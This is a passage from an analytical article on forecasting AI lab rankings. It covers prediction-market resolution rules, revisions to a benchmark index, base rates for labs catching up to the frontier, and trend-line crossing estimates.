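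If Arena is offline at noon, the rules call for using the first check after the site returns. If Arena never returned, the June contract would have used another source, but the December contract would resolve to "Other", and everyone who had bet on a named company would lose. The December rules also exclude models that Arena marks "AutoEval", which suggests they were scored automatically instead of by votes.

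Kalshi's monthly contract is about individual models. Its terms, *TOPMODEL*, set the check at 10 a.m. and use the Rank (UB), or "upper bound", column. Arena gives every score a confidence interval, and a model's rank in this column is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,528. If each score had a margin of error of six points, Carbon's interval would begin at 1,533 and Argon's would end at 1,534, so the two would share a rank.

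Kalshi breaks such ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. The model with the highest score always ranks first by this method, because no other model's whole interval can lie above its own. So the rule usually gives the same winner as choosing the model with the highest score. Kalshi's terms don't mention style control, but DeFi Rate reports that the December market leaves it off, as Polymarket's does.

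### Companies, models and dates

A contract on a company and a contract on a named model can settle differently on the same leaderboard, because the company contract also covers any model the company releases before the deadline. Google won Polymarket's October market, while all three models that Kalshi had listed for October lost. In July, Anthropic won on Polymarket, while traders put almost $1.7 million into Kalshi contracts that all settled as No. DeFi Rate points out that adding up Kalshi's prices for the Claude models doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning, because the winner may be a Claude model that Kalshi never listed.

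Polymarket has also offered contracts on named models. One for 8 May, which Accrue also reproduces, did not allow models to be added after the market opened and grouped all unlisted models under "Other". Another, in Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?*, treated versions of the same model with and without the suffix "-thinking" as separate competitors.

Labs also replace models quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored four points higher (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*, 2026). Kalshi's terms let a contract follow a model that is renamed but don't mention successors, so someone who had bet on GPT-6 Sol would probably have been left with the old model. For a forecast about a lab, a contract on the company is nearly always better than one on a model.

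The choice of dates can also change the answer. The monthly markets resolve on who leads at one moment, but a question can instead cover any time before a deadline. OpenAI had drawn level with Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index by 9 September, but Claude Opus 5.5 put Anthropic ahead again on the 22nd. "Will OpenAI draw level at any time in September?" would therefore have resolved Yes, while "Will OpenAI be level at the end of September?" would have resolved No.

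Kalshi also has an any-time contract, *TOPAI*, in which a company wins if it has the top-ranked model at 10 a.m. on any day before the deadline. Around the middle of 2026, Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* showed OpenAI at 51%, Meta at 28% and xAI at 23%. In Polymarket's contract for the end of June, the same companies stood at 3.8%, 0.3% and 0.7%. The full-year odds are higher partly because the period is longer and partly because a single day in first place is enough.

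The any-time contract is stricter, however, because a tie for first place doesn't count. The ranking again uses upper bounds, so a company may need a lead large enough to separate the intervals. On a literal reading of the terms, a company would fail even if its two best models tied with each other. Google might have failed this way in November, when its models held the first three places on Arena.

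If a question asks whether a lab will lead at any time before the deadline, a brief lead is enough to settle it as Yes. If it is checked only once, the result depends on what one web page shows at that moment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how relying on one web page went wrong in a Polymarket bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The rules relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map falsely showed the town in Russian hands. Polymarket settled on Yes, the change disappeared from the map, and the institute called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. Nobody is known to have altered an AI leaderboard in this way, but a mistaken score at the time of the check would have the same effect. Requiring a lead to last seven days avoids most of the risk.

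### GPT-6 Astra and the moving index

Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 66 on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 two days later, according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)* (Artificial Analysis). That was no better than the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

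The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.2 of the index. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, because the best models had nearly mastered it. It added AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects that run over several weeks, and GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now second, four points ahead of Sol.

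Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 within days. It replaced a test of command-line work with a harder edition, and a test of banking tasks with a broader test of business workflows. Astra and Fable 5.1, which had been five points apart, now tied at 53, and Sol scored 47.

The ranking changed again on 27 October with version 5, for which Artificial Analysis redesigned most of the index. Astra scored 57, one point behind Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol came third with 55, so Fable 5.1 must have scored at most 55.

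| Index version | Date of scores | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 1–3 September | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Second place | First place |
| 4.3 | 9 September | 53 | 53 |
| 5.0 | 27 October | 57 | 55 at most |

The index is a weighted average, so the gap between models A and B is

gap = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

where each w is the weight of a test, and a and b are the two models' scores on it. If each model is better at some of the tests, a change of tests or weights can put either one first. On GDP.pdf, Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. At a weight of 10%, this test alone gave Astra 0.7 points on its rival. The harder command-line test, with 59.1% against 52.0%, was worth another 0.7. Version 4.2 also halved the weight of GDPval-AA, a test of paid professional tasks on which Astra had done worse than Sol. No single change closed the gap.

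Artificial Analysis said it made the changes to get harder, more realistic tasks and more tests with private questions or answers. It wrote that each change "stands on its own merits". The private share of the index rose from 20% to 40% in version 4.2, then to 45%, and then to 60% in version 5. The firm had been working on version 5 for months and had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during the summer's launches, but it decided that models were improving too fast to wait.

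Critics online objected to the timing. The old index had rated Astra no higher than Sol, contrary to many users' experience, and the firm changed the index one day later. Some suspected that it had rushed the update to make the scores fit expectations. Others thought the new tests were better but said the firm should have introduced them before the two launches. One suggestion was to revise the index on a fixed schedule, regardless of the latest results.

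The new order was probably closer to the truth, since the ECI also ranked Astra ahead of Fable 5.1. But the critics are right about the method. If a firm looks for faults in its tests mainly after a surprising result, it will miss faults that produce expected results. Revisions will then tend to move scores toward what people already believe about the labs. A fixed schedule for revisions would reduce this problem but would also leave outdated tests in the index for longer.

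How often the benchmark changes matters more to a forecaster than why it changes. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists eight new versions between June and November 2026, or about one every three weeks. Four changed the set of tests. The others were patches, but even a patch can decide a close question. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer AI models for grading answers and updated the banking test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one of Meta's rose by 2.7.

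A switch to a harder test affects questions about a fixed score most. The top score on the index was 66 on 1 September and 53 eight days later, which made a yes to "Will any lab reach 70 by the end of the year?" much less likely. Questions about the gap between two labs are affected less, because a harder test lowers both scores, but Astra's case shows that they can be affected too.

If a question uses whichever version of the index is current at the deadline, the challenger might not have a score yet, because Artificial Analysis needs time to retest older models. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of model designs that also shows their index scores. On 2 November, six days after version 5 launched, 87 of the gallery's models had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a score on the new version. Raschka records the version and date with every score, keeps old scores in a separate field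 and never fills a gap in one version with a number from another. People who write forecasting questions could do the same.

### Which models count

A scoreboard can rank models that customers cannot use. In mid-June, a week after Claude Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it first with 60 points but noted that it was "currently unavailable". The best available model was Claude Opus 4.8 with 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 55. OpenAI was therefore one point behind if only available models counted, and five points behind otherwise.

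The 60-point score was also labeled "with Opus 4.8 fallback", which means that the older model handled some requests in place of Fable 5, so the score reflects both models. Fable 5.1's scores in September came with a fallback too. It seems fair to count such a score if customers get the same arrangement, but the rules should settle this in advance.

Release dates are often unclear. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to "a limited set of organizations" on the first day and to other customers over the following days. As with Gemini 4 Argon, a question has to specify which date counts. This problem arose on Polymarket, where traders had bet more than $59 million on whether the company itself would launch its American platform before the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that traders disagreed over whether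 the platform was "live" after the company let in a small group of testers that November.

At Kalshi, a staff member decides such cases. Polymarket puts disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners. Everyone therefore tries to vote with the majority, and the correct answer is usually the easiest one to agree on. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, both systems mostly work, nearly all the famous disputes came from ambiguous rules, and probably no one can write rules for every possible event. But questions about AI models keep running into the same few problems, and rules can cover those.

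A question about open-weight models needs to specify whether a model counts before its weights are published. When version 5 of the index came out, the top open-weight entry was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46 points, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that people could download had 32. The open-weight gap that day was 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro counted and 26 if it did not.

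Effort settings can make an even larger difference. On version 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 29 points more at its highest setting than at its lowest. Comparing each lab's best setting is the simplest rule, but it leaves out cost. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. A question written for buyers could set a limit of $5 per task, which would have excluded Fable 5.1 at its highest setting.

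### A vague question, rewritten

Take the question "Will Meta close the gap with the leading AI labs by spring?" It doesn't name a measure, a margin or a date, and "leading labs" could mean one company or three. A version that a stranger could settle might look like this:

> At noon Eastern Time on 31 March 2027, will Meta's best model be no more than 3 points behind the best model from any other company on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index?

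The margin of 3 points is the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-November, when their best models scored 65 and 62. A Yes would put Meta about as close to the leader as OpenAI was then. The question also needs a few rules:

- A model counts if any business in the United States can use it at the check time without special approval. Public previews count. Models that only partners can use don't count, and neither do models that their maker has withdrawn or suspended. The same conditions apply to Meta and its rivals.
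- Each company gets its highest score at any effort setting that customers can choose. A score with a fallback counts if customers get the same fallback. Estimates that Artificial Analysis publishes before it has finished its own tests don't count.
- Scores count as the site displays them, in whole points. A gap of exactly 3 points means Yes.
- If the site is offline, the first check after it returns settles the question. If it stays offline for 14 days, the question is void.
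- If the index has changed since version 5.0.1, the version in force at the deadline determines which two models to compare. If both also have scores on version 5.0.1, those older scores settle the question. Otherwise the new scores do.

The last rule works only if the question writer saves a copy of the scores every week, because a new version replaces the old numbers on the site.

If the rule had been applied to OpenAI in September, with version 4.1.1 as the starting point, the models selected using version 4.3 would have been Astra and Fable 5.1. Both had scores on version 4.1.1, 61 and 66 respectively, so the answer would have been No, and the revision alone could not have changed it to Yes. If OpenAI had released a stronger model after the revision, that model would have had no score on version 4.1.1, and the question would have been settled using version 4.3.

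In that second case, the margin may no longer mean what it did when the question opened. Version 5 made the open-weight gap four times as large, and a Meta model released after a similar change would face a much harder test than the question's author intended. If the set of tests kept changing as often as it did in the second half of 2026, it would change two or three more times before the end of March, although the pace may slow now that version 5 is out. A forecaster should allow for this in the probability. For questions that run longer than a few months, a scale built for comparisons over time is safer, such as the ECI or the Progress Index that Artificial Analysis launched with version 5.

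## How fast labs have caught up before

A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. It gives a forecaster a number to start from before looking at the details of one lab. Google after Bard and DeepSeek with R1 come to mind first because those labs caught up, but a usable base rate also has to include the labs that didn't.

### Sixteen setbacks

Here a *setback* begins on the day a lab's lag on the ECI reaches six months, whether because the lab released a weak model or released nothing for a while. A *recovery* is a release that brings the lag down to two months or less. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so results for other thresholds appear below.

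For a lab that used to lead, the lag must be counted from when a rival model first matched the lab's score, not from the lab's own release. Otherwise OpenAI's lag would have jumped from zero to 11.6 months in February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat the year-old GPT-4 by one point.

The list includes the twelve labs that have released at least one model that Epoch AI has scored and estimates took at least 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, about a twentieth of GPT-4's total. Amazon qualifies with Nova Pro, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates qualifies with Falcon-180B. Microsoft is excluded because Phi-4 falls just short of the compute threshold. The Chinese lab MiniMax has a scored model but no compute estimate for it; including it would add one more unfinished case. Timing for each lab starts no earlier than its first scored general-purpose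 model.

The scores run to 16 June 2026. A plus sign marks a setback that was still going on that day.

| Lab | Setback began | Recovery | Months | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 Sep 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5.5 | Recovered with Claude 3 Opus |
| Google | 14 Sep 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 8.0 | Recovered with Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Meta | 14 Sep 2023 | 23 Jul 2024 | 10.3 | Recovered with Llama 3.1 405B |
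| TII | 14 Sep 2023 | – | 33.0+ | Unfinished |
| Alibaba | 24 Sep 2023 | – | 32.7+ | Unfinished |
| Mistral | 27 Sep 2023 | – | 32.6+ | Unfinished |
| DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 20 Jan 2025 | 8.5 | Recovered with R1 |
| Amazon | 3 Dec 2024 | – | 18.4+ | Unfinished |
| Meta | 20 Dec 2024 | – | 17.8+ | Unfinished |
| xAI | 12 Mar 2025 | – | 15.1+ | Unfinished |
| Google | 12 Mar 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 | 0.4 | Recovered with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
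| DeepSeek | 17 Jun 2025 | – | 12.0+ | Unfinished |
| Moonshot AI | 12 Jul 2025 | – | 11.1+ | Unfinished |
| Anthropic | 25 Sep 2025 | 5 Feb 2026 | 4.4 | Recovered with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Z.ai | 30 Sep 2025 | – | 8.5+ | Unfinished |
| Google | 16 Oct 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 1.1 | Recovered with Gemini 3 Pro |

The first four rows share a start date because the index has no scores for models released before 2023. A lab that was weaker than GPT-4 in 2023 was behind by at least the time since GPT-4's release. Google's first row also depends on the assumption that Bard and the PaLM 2 models, which have no scores, were weaker than GPT-4. They probably were, because Gemini 1.0 Pro came later and was still nine points below GPT-4.

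OpenAI is the only one of the twelve labs that never fell six months behind. Anthropic, the leader in late 2026, fell that far behind twice. The second setback may be partly due to how the index measures ability, since Claude models have done better at fixing software than their general scores predict.

Recoveries often didn't last. Five of the seven labs that recovered had another setback by June 2026. Meta and DeepSeek had theirs only five months after recovering.

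### Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, a week after GPT-4 came out. Gemini 1.5 Pro brought Google to within about a month of the frontier in May 2024, but Google didn't take the lead until Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Counted from September 2023, Google took eight months to get close and 18 months to get ahead, so its catch-up time depends on which of these counts as catching up.

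Google's two setbacks in 2025 were much milder. Between September 2024 and March 2025 it released several new models, but the best of them scored 0.3 points less than OpenAI's o1-mini, so Google's lag, counted from o1-mini's release date, kept growing. The lag passed six months on 12 March, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place 13 days later. In the autumn Google's best model was aging again, and Gemini 3 Pro took the lead 33 days after the lag reached six months. Both times Google was near the end of a release cycle, so it would have been a mistake to treat the six-month lag as a sign of decline and bet against the company.

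xAI is the hardest case to classify. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.10, exactly the same to two decimals as OpenAI's o3 from April. That puts xAI 2.8 months behind on release day, so the table doesn't count it as a recovery. If Grok 4 had scored a hundredth of a point more, the first rival to match it would have been o3-pro, which was only a month old. In an earlier set of scores, Epoch AI had Grok 4 at 147.43 and o3 at 147.27, and by those numbers xAI did recover that July, after about four months.

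Grok 4.20 came close again in February 2026, scoring 154.25, which put it 2.2 months behind, but its confidence interval is 148.8 to 161.3. Grok 4.3, a beta version released in April, scored only 148.94, less than two points above the nine-month-old Grok 4. A lab's newer model rarely scores five points below its last one, so one of these two scores is probably inaccurate. Excluding Grok 4.20, xAI would have been more than eight months behind in April.

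xAI then improved very quickly. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index on 8 July, six points behind the leader. In August, Axios reported that Grok 4.6 was "essentially even" with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about five weeks earlier. If a recovery on that index counts, xAI's setback lasted 17 months. But by late October, no Grok model was among the index's top six.

DeepSeek and Mistral went the other way. The next table gives their lags on release day.

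| Model | Released | ECI | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sep 2025 | 144.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 146.6 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 149.7 | 8.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 127.5 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 (update) | Nov 2024 | 128.7 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 7.8 |

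After R1, each DeepSeek model in the table was better than the one before it but further behind the frontier at release. DeepSeek gained ten points in the 15 months between R1 and V4-Pro, while the frontier gained more than 18. R1 had caused a shock in January 2025, and many people took it as a sign that DeepSeek would soon lead.

Mistral never met the two-month test. Its lag had grown to nearly 18 months by February 2026, and measured from actual models it was 21 months in mid-June. Missing data may explain some of this lag, because the August 2025 version of Mistral Medium has no score. Amazon's row has the same problem, since its only scored model is from December 2024. But Epoch AI concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier, so a long absence from the index is weak evidence that a lab hasn't come close.

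### Why unfinished cases count

The seven recoveries took 5.5 months on average. That average understates how long a lab in trouble is likely to need, because it leaves out nine other setbacks that had already lasted between 8.5 and 33 months without a recovery.

Statisticians call such cases *censored*, meaning that the observation ended before the event happened, if it ever will. Treating them all as permanent failures would also be wrong. Z.ai had been behind for only 8.5 months when the data ended, which is about how long DeepSeek took to recover. A good estimate therefore records Z.ai's catch-up time as more than 8.5 months.

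The usual method is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*. For each recovery, count the setbacks that had lasted at least that long, and call the number n. Then multiply:

share still behind = (1 − 1/n₁) × (1 − 1/n₂) × …

with one factor for each recovery so far. A censored case counts toward n for as long as someone was watching and then drops out.

The fastest recovery came after 13 days, when all 16 setbacks were still ongoing, so the first factor is 15/16. Three more recoveries within six months lower the product, which is the share still behind, to 12/16, or 75%. Two more, at 8.0 and 8.5 months, lower it to 10/16. Z.ai then drops out, which leaves nine setbacks. Meta's recovery after 10.3 months multiplies the share by 8/9, which lowers it to 56%.

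About 25% of setbacks ended within six months and 44% within a year. No recovery in the table took longer than 10.3 months, so the estimated share of setbacks still unresolved never falls below 56%, and the median recovery time can't be estimated. A simple count of seven recoveries in 16 cases also gives 44%, but only because most of the unresolved cases are old. The two methods would give different results if the table included more recent setbacks.

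The standard formula for sampling error gives a 90% range of 12% to 48% for the chance of recovery within six months, and 27% to 67% within a year. These ranges are too narrow because the formula assumes the 16 cases are independent. Three of them are Google's, and all the labs were chasing the same few leaders, so a strong release by OpenAI delays recovery for every lab that is still behind.

xAI's August comeback shows how much one case matters. Counting it as a recovery after 17 months, when only six setbacks in the table had reached that age, lowers the share still behind from 56% to 46%. The median recovery time would then be 17 months, where before it had none.

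### Other thresholds

The next table repeats the estimate with different definitions. In the last row a lab recovers only by taking first place.

| Setback begins at | Recovery means | Setbacks | Recoveries | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months behind | 2 months behind or less | 16 | 7 | 25% | 44% |
| 6 months behind | 3 months behind or less | 19 | 10 | 33% | 58% |
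| 9 months behind | 2 months behind or less | 13 | 4 | 16% | 33% |
| 6 months behind | Taking the lead | 13 | 3 | 15% | 15% |

Raising the limit from two months to three adds two recoveries by xAI and one by Alibaba. Alibaba's only just qualifies, because Qwen2.5-72B came out on 19 September 2024, one day short of three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A limit of four months would also include Meta's Muse Spark, at 3.9 months.

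Starting the clock at nine months removes Google's two short setbacks and Anthropic's second, which were the easiest to recover from, so the result is a better guide for a lab in real trouble. The last row applies to questions about who will be first, but it has only three recoveries, two by Google and one by Anthropic.

The results depend even more on which frontier model the lag is counted from. All these lags are counted from the one that scored just above the challenger. If they were counted from the one just below, Llama 3.1 405B would have been 2.3 months behind at release, Gemini 1.5 Pro 2.5 months and DeepSeek-R1 4.3 months, and all three would fail the two-month test. The four recoveries that would still pass were all by Google and Anthropic.

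A forecaster should therefore take the base rate from the row whose definition is closest to the question, because an average over the rows would mix different events. The starting probability for coming within three months of the frontier should be about twice as high as the one for taking the lead.

### Followers that keep pace

Many challengers neither recover nor collapse. They improve about as fast as the leaders and stay a similar distance behind for years.

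Chinese models as a group are the best-documented example. Epoch AI found that they trailed the leaders by an average of seven months in the three years to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Even DeepSeek's R1 did not bring the gap below four months. Counting from the model ranked just below R1 gives a gap of 4.3 months, which is consistent with that minimum.

Chinese labs as a group have kept pace more steadily than any one of them. DeepSeek had the best Chinese score at the start of 2025, Alibaba in July, and Moonshot in November. In spring 2026, the top Chinese score passed from Alibaba to Z.ai to Moonshot and back to Alibaba within two months. The probability that at least one Chinese lab comes within four months of the leaders should therefore be much higher than the probability that DeepSeek does.

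Open-weight models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI first put their average lag at three months, or about seven ECI points. The later estimate, for the period since January 2026, was four months and eight points. Bogaart and colleagues describe this as a slight widening since October 2025. A one-month change is well within the uncertainty of these estimates, so it's weak evidence that open-weight developers are falling further behind.

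The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so it would normally take almost seven months to gain eight points. It took only four partly because the frontier moved unusually fast that winter, from 150.5 in October 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026. When the leaders speed up, a follower's gap in points can grow even if its lag in months doesn't.

The base rate also depends on which index is used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the same backward-looking lag to the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on that index when it came out in June, which put it 3.4 months behind. On the ECI it scored below Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag was 6.9 months. A lag measured on one index therefore can't serve as the base rate for a question that resolves on the other.

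The natural starting forecast for a lab or group of this kind is that it will be about as far behind in six months as it is now. Moving far from that forecast requires specific evidence, such as a much larger training run or several releases in a row that were each closer to the frontier at release than the last.

### How long leads last

A challenger's chances also depend on how secure the leader's position is. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, between February 2024 and June 2026. They stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. GPT-4 had led for about a year.

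The seven-week figure is less encouraging for challengers than it sounds, because about half of the 17 lead changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, ignoring models that came out on the same day, the lead passed from one company to another only eight times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took the figures as a sign of much fiercer competition.

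| Leading company | From | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 194 |
| Google | 25 Mar 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 187+ |

The median completed lead in this table is 72 days, but the spread matters more. OpenAI held first place for more than six months on three occasions, the last of which was still running in mid-June 2026, while Google lost first place within about three weeks both times it led. Only three labs led during these more than three years, so the frequent changes at the top are poor evidence that a fourth will join them.

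Some changes of leader also rest on very small differences in score. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new leader, and acknowledges that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically clear changes. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, giving Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI later updated its scores, which put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points and removed Anthropic's lead from the record without any new release.

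### Which past cases are comparable

The oldest recoveries in the table are probably the least useful. When Anthropic, Google and Meta caught up in 2024, the frontier had hardly moved, since the best score rose by just one point in the year after GPT-4. Between June 2024 and June 2025 it rose by 18. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster. A challenger today therefore has to improve much more to catch up in the same number of months. But new methods can help challengers too. DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model* trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, only four months after OpenAI introduced the first such model.

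Outsiders can estimate a lab's computing power better than its other resources, but computing power is a poor predictor of how a single release will perform. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 3 took about 100 times as much computation as training DeepSeek's R1, yet R1 came out first and scored slightly higher (139.7 against 139.1). A shortage of compute may matter more over several releases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 had 16 months earlier, and about a seventh of the rough estimate for GPT-5. That could be one reason DeepSeek fell back after R1, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

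Staff changes are harder to interpret. Axios described Google's position in August 2026 as shaky after setbacks to its Gemini models and an exodus of researchers, including its chief scientist. Two months later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored nine ECI points above its previous model. Researchers who leave may have already finished most of the work on a lab's next model, so their departure could take more than a few months to affect its scores. The same delay applies to a lab that has just hired a new team.

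The cause of a setback deserves more weight. Google was behind in 2025 because its next big model wasn't out yet, and the setback ended the day it released that model. DeepSeek released new models regularly and fell further behind with almost every one, so another release was unlikely to be enough to catch up. Amazon and TII may not have been trying to reach the frontier. Having led before also seems to help. Only two setbacks in the table, Anthropic's second and Google's third, happened to labs that had already held first place on the ECI, and both ended within five months.

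Copying can help a challenger catch up faster, but it can also limit how far the challenger gets. A challenger can train its own model on a released model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, publishing smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's output. Because distillation needs a finished model to learn from, it is more useful for matching earlier frontier models than for surpassing current ones. This would help explain why so many followers keep pace without taking the lead. Cases in which the challenger had to invent its own method are therefore a poor guide to cases in which it can copy, and vice versa.

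Labs have recovered from setbacks at very different *hazard rates*, meaning the chance per month that a lab recovers if it hasn't already. Google and Anthropic made five recoveries in 19 months of setbacks, or about 26% a month. The other nine labs made two in 200 months, or 1% a month. At the lower rate, a lab has about a 6% chance of recovering within six months, with a 90% range from 1% to 17%. The contrast is too large to ignore, though splitting the labs after seeing their results exaggerates it.

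Neither group fits Meta or xAI well, because both labs have far more money and compute than most of the nine but neither has ever led the index. Together, the two made one recovery in 43 months of setbacks, which implies about a 13% chance of recovery in the next six months. If xAI's comeback in August counts, the figure rises to about 22%. A reasonable starting estimate is that a well-funded challenger six months behind has a 10% to 25% chance of getting within two months of the frontier in half a year. The chance of taking the lead in that time should be lower.

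## Extending trend lines to a crossing date

Besides base rates from other labs' records, a forecaster can use the challenger's own record if it has released several models. If the challenger has been improving faster than the leader, the forecaster can extend both trend lines to the date they cross. The calculation is easy, but small errors in the two rates of improvement can move that date by years.

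### The formula and its error

Suppose a challenger is g points behind and improves by b points a year, while the leader improves by a points a year. The gap then shrinks by b − a points a year, so

years until the lines cross = g / (b − a)

A challenger that is 8 points behind the leader and improves by 20 points a year, while the leader improves by 15, needs 8 / (20 − 15) = 1.6 years, or about 19 months, to catch up.

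If the challenger's true rate is 23 points a year, the lines cross after one year. If it is 17, they cross after four. The error is 3 points in both cases, but the higher rate brings the date forward by seven months, while the lower rate pushes it back by 29. This is because the formula divides by the difference between the two labs' rates, so the result grows quickly as that difference approaches zero. At 15 points a year or less, the challenger never catches up.

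Errors of this size are normal. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 13 to 18 ECI points a year for the frontier's rate between spring 2024 and the end of 2025. Most challengers have fewer releases to fit a line to, so their rates are less certain. The next table assumes that both rates in the example have a standard error of 3 points a year, so each estimate has about a two-in-three chance of being within 3 points of the true rate.

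| Lines cross within | Advantage needed (points a year) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 | Under 1% |
| 1 year | 8 | 24% |
| 2 years | 4 | 59% |
| 4 years | 2 | 76% |
| Ever | More than 0 | 88% |

The median is still 19 months, but there is a 12% chance that the lines never meet. An average date would be meaningless because some possible dates are infinitely far away. The probability of a crossing before the deadline is therefore a better forecast than a date. The table also treats progress as smooth, but real scores jump with each release, so the six-month figure is probably too low.

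The same calculation works in months. At the leader's pace of 15 points a year, an 8-point gap is a lag of 6.4 months. The challenger improves a third faster than the leader, so its lag shrinks by a third of a month every month and reaches zero after the same 19 months.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Jamie Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, extended a chart of the open-weight lag that was circulating on Twitter in June 2026, in a post titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). The lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December.

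Dborin also explained why the trend line might be wrong. Artificial Analysis publishes results for separate benchmarks too, and when Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 of them, the average lag was almost completely flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement had come from coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

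On 3 December Raschka put the lag at 93 days. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The forecast from the headline trend line was off by about three months. The forecast from the flat average was off by less than two months, although that average measured something slightly different.

The Progress Index didn't exist in June, but the forecast would also have missed on the older index Dborin used. It looked close for a while. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, then a month old, on the last version of that index. But no open-weight model improved on K3.1 Pro before the deadline, and by 3 December its lag behind Opus 5.5 had grown to 72 days.

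The crossing date also depended heavily on the last few releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses nearly the same data, shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, falling to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and rising to 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June. A line from the peak to the April figure reaches zero in September 2026, while a line from the peak to the June figure reaches it in March 2027. These two-point lines are crude, but one ordinary release moves the crossing by half a year. The result also depends on where the line starts. *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison of public and private benchmarks described earlier, found the smallest gap in January 2025, and a line that starts there slopes upward.

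Later results support Dborin's suspicion about coding. In October, K3.1 Pro beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work. But it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, while the best model scored 68%. On scientific work in a terminal, Artificial Analysis gave it 34%, compared with 63% for the best model. The gain didn't carry over to every coding test either. On FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private, no open-weight model scored above 28%, and the leader scored 46%.

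### Chinese labs on two indexes

In the July article on Kimi K3, scaling01 made a similar calculation for Chinese and American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese models would pass the best American ones in late 2027. Moonshot alone would overtake Anthropic as early as February 2027. On the ECI, the Chinese and American lines never crossed.

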